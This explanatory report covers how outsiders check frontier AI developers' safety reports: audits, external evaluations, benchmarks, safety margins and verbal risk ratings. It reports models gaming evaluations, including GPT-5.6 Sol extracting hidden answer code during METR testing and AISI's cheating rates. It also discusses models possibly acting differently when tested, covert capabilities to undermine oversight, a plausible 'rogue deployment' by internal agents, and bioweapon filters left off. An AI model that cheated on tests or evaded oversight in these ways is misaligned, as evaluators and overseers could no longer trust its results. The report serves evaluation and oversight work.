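# External audits, benchmarks and disclosure rules in frontier AI safety reporting

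## Safety reports and the outsiders who check them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the best. These companies publish safety reports describing the risks of their models and what they do to reduce them. The reports concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that sabotage the organisations using them.

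The developer writes the safety report, holds nearly all the evidence and profits from the release. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a structural conflict of interest, and mention pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Reports can also contain honest errors, because people who have worked closely together on one system can all overlook the same fault. Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because details of how a model could help with a chemical weapon, or of how its filters work, would help attackers, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Outsiders with no stake in the release therefore tend to lack the information they need to check the report, and those who have it tend to be paid by the developer.

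### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's own set of rules for which protections it thinks each level of capability requires. These levels are called thresholds, and the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards or stop when a model reaches one. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, monitoring its use or restricting who has access. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. A model would cross one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It would cross another if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five.

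A developer can also revise its own safety policy. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic now says it cannot commit to the industry-wide part on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic revised the text four more times between April and July. Anyone comparing two safety reports therefore has to check which version of the policy applied to each.

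When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model and the tests its staff ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend). Anthropic concludes overall that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the earlier assessment of that model was sound.

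A periodic risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, runs to about 100 pages and assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic expects to issue one every three to six months. For each of four dangers the authors describe the route to harm, name the models concerned, summarise what those models can do, list the safeguards and then state a level of risk. The levels are in words:

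| Danger | Anthropic's stated risk, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with broad access inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up a technical field dramatically | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The report's plan includes two estimates of each risk: the danger that Anthropic's systems add to what other developers' systems already pose, and the danger if every developer had similar models and practices. The two can differ widely, because a company whose rivals are all equally risky adds little danger by the first estimate, however high the total. Anthropic then weighs the risks against the benefits of its staying in business at the frontier, and concludes that its development and deployment of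 AI pass a societal cost-benefit test. No experiment could establish that conclusion, and Anthropic has a large stake in it.

Some reports go to a regulator and stay confidential. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, sets out an approach that California's frontier AI law follows. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify the claims. Anthropic deals with its legal duties in separate documents, partly because its notion of catastrophic risk does not follow any statutory definition. The public report and the regulator's version may therefore differ in what they cover. They may also differ in detail, because developers redact information before publication. In the February report, one appendix appears in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]".

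### Measuring the distance to danger

A model that crosses a threshold can still be acceptable. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, describes a two-stage procedure. Staff first test whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, they apply safeguards, test those, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. A developer can therefore defend a release by arguing either that the model is too weak to do the harm or that it is strong enough but the safeguards hold, and evidence for the first argument is of little use for the second.

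Results at either stage depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full capabilities. They may give it better instructions, more tools or more attempts, or test a version without refusal training. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or the testers failed to bring it out. Even good testing can understate the danger, though less so, because the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

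The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to consider a safety margin, which is the distance left between a model's assessed risk and the unacceptable level after allowing for errors and expected changes. Engineers similarly might post a 20-tonne limit on a bridge that would collapse under 60, because steel corrodes, calculations contain mistakes and lorries get heavier. But engineers can load a test beam until it breaks, and nobody can run an equivalent test with a pandemic, so both the assessed risk and the unacceptable level rest heavily on judgement.

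### Four ways of checking from outside

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluation, verification and auditing, which people often conflate. They define evaluation as any work that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, for instance that a training run used the amount of computing power the company stated. An audit is more systematic. A qualified party examines records, technology and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate, that the company meets a standard, or both. For frontier AI, they also require the auditor to be a third party with deep access to non-public information.

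In practice the outside checks on safety reports differ most in what the outsider gets to see.

| Check | What the outsider sees | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Outside benchmark | A model's answers to a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule | How well does the model do on these tasks, next to other models? |
| External evaluation | The model itself, sometimes with safeguards off | What can the model do when someone else designs the test? |
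| External review | The developer's evidence and reasoning, including some unpublished material | Does the evidence support the stated conclusion? |
| Audit | Models, records, staff and working practices | Are the claims true, and does the company meet the standard? |

A developer might claim that its model, with filters on, will not significantly help a novice produce a biological weapon. A benchmark might supply a score on questions about laboratory problems. The developer did not write the questions, which is an advantage, but it often runs the test itself and chooses the settings. The score also does not show whether someone who can answer questions about pathogens is any closer to a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same doubt about developers' own tests, which may measure little beyond general microbiology knowledge.

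In an external evaluation, people outside the company test the model using methods they choose themselves. Biologists might try to extract a usable protocol, or security specialists might try to get past the filters. METR, a non-profit organisation that mostly studies how AI systems act autonomously, published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. External evaluators learn things about the model that they could not learn from any document. But Brundage and colleagues found that most have the same access as an ordinary customer, and that testing periods rarely exceed a few weeks.

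A reviewer may assess a safety report without using the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes three forms of review, in which reviewers rerun important tests to see whether the results match, study whether the tests measure what the developer claims, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision. One form cannot replace another, since someone who reads only a test's design will not notice a fault that appears when it runs. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. That section takes up about five pages, compared with about 45 on sabotage. METR issued an original review and then an updated one, written to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

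An auditor would also ask whether the filters were on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractors' exchanges with the models. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. Benchmark scores would not have revealed the gap. Evaluators using the public product could not have seen the contractors' channel, and a reviewer relying on the February report would have found real-time classifiers in its list of safeguards. Finding the gap required access to the company's internal traffic and a reason to look there. An auditor might have had both, but could still have missed it.

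Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing in the full sense does not yet exist, although they count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. The line between a thorough external review and a modest audit is therefore blurred. A review becomes an audit when the reviewer can test the developer's factual statements as well as its reasoning, and has a standard to test them against. If that standard is the developer's own safety framework, the company is still being judged partly by rules it wrote.

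### Models that stay inside the company

Checks tied to a model's release come too late for risks that arise during earlier internal use, and they never happen for models that stay internal. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used it internally for work that included model training and security, so any sabotage by the model could have started before customers had access. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff make heavy use of an unreleased system, "Model 2", for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it appears more powerful than Mythos, the company's top-of-the-line model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Such models have no launch to trigger a system card or pre-release evaluation, yet thieves could steal them, employees could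 misuse them, and the models could tamper with the code or training data of their successors. Accurate outside tests of the public product may therefore still mislead people about the company.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed companies rather than individual model releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning those models write out before they answer, and to non-public information on how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers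 cannot tell whether any others dropped out. METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

Three questions about this arrangement remain. The first is whether outside checks constrain what a developer writes or only add an outsider's name to the same conclusion. The second is when stopping a test, audit or disclosure that people expected to continue hides a decline in safety. Axios reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026, a change the public could follow because the company issued both reports. The third question is how far the comparison with financial auditing, the model for this arrangement, holds. Brundage and colleagues treat a system card as the counterpart of a company's financial statements, but accountants count in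 dollars, while Anthropic rates risk with adjectives.

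## How developers work out and state a safety margin

To claim a safety margin, a developer has to choose a harm, set a threshold, test the model, allow for errors and later improvement, assess its safeguards and state a conclusion. The developer has discretion at every step, so two careful companies could test the same model and reach different margins.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) comes closest to a common definition of a safety margin. Its safety and security chapter, drafted by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other experts, gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.1, a developer normally defines measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable with a safety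 margin included. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that testers failed to draw out its full capabilities, or that people get round the safeguards, switch them off or subvert them. It must also take into account any past inaccuracy in similar assessments.

The code doesn't set a numerical safety margin. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk, which could describe a large or a small one, and the developer has to explain it to the EU's AI Office. Measure 3.4 also lets a developer estimate a risk entirely in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". The code is stricter about timing. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it has to act before going further, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model. A company with a small margin and a fast-improving model is therefore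 not supposed to wait until the margin is gone.

### Choosing a harm and a threshold

The code requires every signatory to assess certain harms, but a developer's own framework can be more selective. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of its main analysis. It argued that access to materials holds these weapons back, whereas knowledge can do much more to speed up chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's core categories also leave out cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds this odd.

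Developers can also change what they count as a harm from one report to the next. In February, Anthropic's account of sabotage included models that make innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Its August account of misalignment excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, according to thezvi, so the two ratings cover slightly different risks. Thezvi objects to the exclusion, arguing that most of the harm was incidental in the recent failures at OpenAI that led up to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

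Next the developer needs a threshold, and often two. The first is a real-world condition, such as a model being able to do the work of the company's entire research staff. Nobody can test that directly before release, so staff choose a test score as a second threshold to stand in for it. For automated research, Anthropic's February report used an internal suite of research tasks with a cut-off of 0.6. If a model scored below that, the company would rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. The suite's designer set the cut-off by judgement.

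Developers sometimes change thresholds as models get close to them. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, The Next Web reports. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That would seem to meet the old threshold. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the new one, but said this was much less clear than for previous models.

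There may be a good reason for the change, since a decent textbook could count as significant help. But a reader who saw "below the threshold" in two successive documents could not tell from those words that the threshold had moved. thezvi expects any frontier developer to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if the model is technically below. That may lead to sensible decisions, but it makes the stated distance to the threshold less informative.

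### Testing the model and allowing for error

The developer also chooses which version of the model to test, and when. Anthropic reviews a model before its staff start using it widely, but thezvi notes that much of the evidence at that stage comes from older versions. Model 2, the more capable system that Anthropic keeps for internal use, had not been through all of the company's pre-release tests when the August report came out.

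Given a score and a threshold on the same scale, the margin is a subtraction:

margin = threshold − (measured score + allowances for elicitation, later improvement and sampling error)

Suppose, on an invented scale, that the threshold is 100 and a model scores 62. The developer adds 10 in case testers failed to bring out everything the model can do, 12 for what it may gain from new tools or further training, and 8 for random variation in the test results. The margin is 100 − (62 + 10 + 12 + 8) = 8. Later, another team finds a better way of prompting the same model, and it scores 75. The developer is now more confident that testing brings out what the model can do, so it halves the first allowance to 5. The margin falls to 100 − (75 + 5 + 12 + 8) = 0, although the model has not changed.

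Halving the allowance was also generous, because better elicitation added 13 points when the developer had allowed for 10. Under the EU code, developers should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. That could justify keeping the allowance at 10, which gives a margin of −5, or raising it. A reader who sees only the final margin cannot tell which allowance the developer chose.

Allowances can rarely be added like this on real scales. A gain of ten points near the top of a test may require much more ability than the same gain in the middle. The allowances can also overlap, since a better prompting method discovered after release counts both as missed elicitation and as later improvement. Nor can they be treated as independent random errors, because poor elicitation and later improvement both push the true figure upwards. The usual rule for such errors, taking the square root of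 the sum of their squares, would wrongly reduce the total here from 30 to about 17.5 and so give a margin of 20.5. And there is no obvious way to convert the strength of a filter into points on a capability test.

Sampling error is the easiest of the allowances to handle. Suppose testers attack a filter 300 times, in independent trials, and never get through. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

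Failures this rare do happen. thezvi counts 141,006 cases in which a model in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access, with three incidents of hacking real websites, or about one per 47,000 cases. At that rate, a test with 300 runs would have a greater than 99% chance of finding no incidents.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to one independent trial than to 300. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately and can copy those that have worked for others, so a 1% failure rate in testing could become much higher in practice.

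### When the threshold has gone

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of the harm and must argue that safeguards will prevent it. OpenAI made this change with GPT-6 Astra in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model would reach Critical in cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model, as described in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

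"Cannot rule out" is roughly what a developer should say when the allowances have used up the margin, even if the measured score is still under the threshold. A developer that rates a model Critical is making the stronger claim that the model has the capability. Once Astra has that rating, tests of what it can do no longer give much reassurance about releasing it. The important evidence is how often its refusals fail, whether thieves could take the model, and how well OpenAI has vetted the people with full access. The allowance for later improvement also matters here, because OpenAI first treated a launch as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026 and reached Critical about seven months later.

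A developer can argue in the same document that safeguards contain one risk and that the model is not capable enough to pose another. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That crosses a capability threshold, so Anthropic relies on the biological safeguards it had already used for Fable 5. It still argues, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons. If the safeguards failed, only the argument about known weapons would fail with them.

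For sabotage, a developer can also argue that the model is capable of the harm but not disposed to do it. Anthropic accepted in February that some of its models met the capability threshold in its recommendations for the industry, because staff relied heavily on the models, which had extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to act on their own. The company therefore needed a strong argument that its models would not carry out serious sabotage, and concluded that it had made one. Much of that argument depended on tests of the models' behaviour, which are reliable only if the models do not behave differently when they suspect a test.

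### What Anthropic reported in February

The February section on automated research is a useful example of how test results are turned into a risk rating, because it is short and gives most of its evidence in one table. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all of the company's research, and rated the risk very low.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
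| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 21.24 of 45 solved on average |
| First internal research suite | At or close to the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal research suite | 0.613, above the cut-off of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
| Speed of improvement across models | Relatively steady, with low confidence |

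A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The first internal suite was saturated or nearly saturated. On the second suite, the model had passed the cut-off, so the margin was −0.013 before any allowances.

Anthropic reasonably replied that passing a cut-off for ruling something out only means the company has lost one way of showing that the model is weak, and that matching an entry-level researcher on tidy tasks is a long way from replacing a whole research department. But without that evidence of weakness, the conclusion depends heavily on the survey. Even if the 16 respondents had been a random sample of technical staff, getting no positive answers would be compatible with about 17% of staff thinking the model could replace a junior colleague. The respondents also all worked for Anthropic, and some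 of their experience was with earlier versions of the model.

The same people estimated that the model had raised their productivity by a median of 100%, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%. By August, Anthropic's policy treated a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of automation as a threshold in its own right. Personal productivity is a different measure, since research also has to wait for experiments to run, but the median answer suggests that the margin was thinner than "very low" implies. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

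### What changed by August

By August, Anthropic's clearest tests of automated research no longer registered gains in capability, The Next Web reports. In one newer test, CoBench, a model must diagnose the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview, the company's April model, handles reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

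Model 2's CoBench score of 62.8% is 22.2 points below 85%, before allowances. How long that margin might last depends on the measure used to project progress. Model 2 scored 12.5 points more than Mythos 5 on CoBench, and two more gains of that size would take the score past 85%. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead, with wide error bars, which thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress. The CoBench problems are also a selected set, so the score does not mean that Model 2 can do 62.8% of a researcher's job. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk low, with less confidence than before. That rating had also risen from "very low", although most of the coverage, including Axios's story, led with misalignment.

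*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the more elaborate model behind the misalignment rating. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned behaviour, after allowing for whatever prevents it. For misalignment that arises naturally and could cause harm by one of eight listed routes, it distinguishes known problems, severe unknown problems that would appear across a wide range of inputs, and severe unknown problems that would appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each is its likelihood multiplied by the harm that would follow and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent.

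| Type of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many inputs | Very low | Not given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular contexts | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with likelihood | Low |

The table is useful for showing how the argument fits together, but ratings such as "low" can't be multiplied to give an overall probability. Three "low" probabilities multiply to one in a thousand if "low" means 10%, but one in a million if it means 1%. The estimates also depend on one another. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight. Most of the other claims rely on treating the absence of observed catastrophic misbehaviour as evidence that there is none, which works only if the central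 claim is true. If the models could hide such misbehaviour, several of the "low" ratings in the table would be wrong at once.

Anthropic's overall risk rating could not have been "very low", as thezvi points out, because Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support" a "very low" rating. It said it had moved to "low" to reflect uncertainty after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In terms of the formula, it increased the allowance for error rather than the measured score. The change was not a formality, since senior people at Anthropic argued on both sides, according to a review of the draft that the company asked one of its own models to write.

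The August report also contains a large correction on chemical and biological weapons, because of the eleven-month gap in the filters on contractors' exchanges. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. A flag intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many could not have screened out the kind of attacker the filters were meant to stop. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. The company now says the risk in February was "low", not "very low" as it published at the time.

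Anthropic had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, about 378 from contractors whose job was to attack the safeguards, and 62 from other sources. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 contractor transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size is consistent with as many as roughly 35 bad transcripts among the 378. This matters because Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors in the role that produced those transcripts. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and that seems plausible. But it also says that other such gaps are now more likely to exist without its knowledge, which is a reason to widen the allowance for failed safeguards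 in its other ratings.

### What a verbal rating tells the reader

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment four times in ten months. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contains the first rating, and the update Anthropic issued for Claude Mythos Preview contains the third.

| Date | Stated risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
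| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Low |

These ratings show which way Anthropic thinks the risk is moving, but little about how far it has moved. In April the company judged that the risk had risen, but not enough to leave "very low", so it had to add a qualification. No strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", as thezvi complains. He was inclined to say medium based on the same August evidence Anthropic used, and without a definition it is hard to show that either is mistaken.

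The bands may be very wide. In August, according to thezvi, Anthropic put the chance that a given hostile actor attempts a novel biological weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance of use at 5–20% per decade. For one actor, the product lies between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The overall estimates he cites run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such actors. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and the event could be at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19. Anthropic summed up the biological risk as low but not negligible, though many readers would not call a 2% chance per decade of such an event low.

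A safety margin depends on both the rated risk and the level of risk at which the developer would stop. If a developer reports only that the risk is "low", readers can't tell whether it would stop at "medium", "high" or some other level.

There is a case for describing risk in words rather than with a single figure. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how likely catastrophic effects from automated research were, and a figure of 0.3% would have hidden that disagreement. A range with reasons would hide less, and the EU code permits one. The code also asks developers to tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their justification would no longer hold. Such a condition might be a score above 85% on CoBench, or the discovery of another channel without filters. Outsiders could check whether it had occurred without first agreeing on what "low" means.

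## What outside benchmarks reveal about a safety margin

A developer can't rewrite the questions in an outside benchmark when one of its models nears a threshold, and readers can compare the model's score with those of rivals if all the models are tested under the same conditions. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, runs every model on the same setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

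A benchmark constrains a safety report most when the developer argues that its model is too weak to do harm, because a high enough score would contradict that argument. OpenAI made this argument in its GPT-5.6 system card, where it rated the models below Critical in cybersecurity. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not attack hardened targets from start to finish on their own.

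The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later tested AI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated company network for testers to attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI planted no route into the network and gave the models only an objective. Sol failed every time, which fits OpenAI's claim. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. If Sol had done the same, OpenAI would have struggled to defend its rating.

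### What a reader needs besides the score

A score means little to someone who doesn't know how the tester obtained it. For Zero Energy, most of the necessary details are public.

| Detail | Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Model version | A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Tools | A machine with standard security-testing software; no login details and no internet |
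| Test software and setup | Automated protection on the network's computers, but no human or AI defenders |
| Attempts | 12 for each Astra model |
| Compute | Median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra |
| Scoring rule | Success means gaining administrative control of the research part of the network |
| Excluded runs | One run of GPT-6 Astra |

Each of these can change the result or its meaning. If AISI had capped spending at $150 a run, GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded in at most half of its runs instead of all of them. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Excluding the one run was harmless here because, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve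 hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut it short. But a tester who could drop runs without saying so could turn a mediocre success rate into a perfect one.

AISI also disclosed that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started further inside the network than intended. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

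### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model each task and controls what the model can remember, and it can matter more than anything else in the table above.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

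| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better using OpenAI's features with no reasoning effort than using the Standard harness with maximum effort. Its best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter better shows what the model can do when used as its maker intended.

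A safety margin should normally start from the higher figure, since a person misusing the model could use the same features. If a developer had run only the Standard harness and allowed 10 points for missed elicitation, as in the invented example in the previous section, the allowance would have been 27 points too small.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still a very large gain.

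Sol's low score had already puzzled OpenAI. In July it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which shows Sol solving all six levels of a game. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI had good reason to investigate because it wanted a high score. A developer has much less reason to look for a missing setting when a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities would let it release a model.

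### Scoring a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used a suite of over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

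METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer notes that Sol, at 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. It would be far ahead of both at 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

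METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, works for measuring whether a model can do the work as intended. It's less suitable for a safety margin, because getting round a test's rules is a relevant skill for a model that might sabotage its developer or attack a network. But counting every cheat as a success is also misleading, since a model that finds the answer to a week-long task in a hidden file has not shown that it can do a week's work. A report could give the time horizon under the usual rule and, separately, how often the model cheated and what it had to do to succeed.

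METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust, so it relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer. From these it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research.

AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cybersecurity evaluations, as reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and Sol's cheating rate was 12.6%. AISI counts as cheating any action that serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. METR's definition also covers exploiting bugs in the test environment, so the two organisations' rates are hard to compare. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

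### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs from public projects. A model reads a description of each bug and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI selected the 500 problems in 2024 from an older, larger set, so the benchmark was never entirely external for OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The most common flaw was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as the name of a new function.

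That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best models already scored 80.9%.

Some models had already seen the answers, a problem testers call contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth about six points on the full benchmark. In one case its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three reproduced fixes or descriptions from memory. Gemini gave details of the fix, including the line numbers, from only a problem's ID.

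Faulty tests make a model look weaker than it is, while contamination makes it look stronger, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. Anthropic's February risk report included Claude Opus 4.6's score of 21.24 out of 45 (47%) on hard SWE-bench Verified problems. If faults were as common among those 45 as among OpenAI's 138, a model could fairly solve only about 18. The two sets differ, so this is only an illustration, but the same score could come from a model that fails about half the problems or from one that solved every problem it fairly could and had memorized solutions to a few others.

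OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and retracted its advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review, and the other 445 did not get the same scrutiny. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken.

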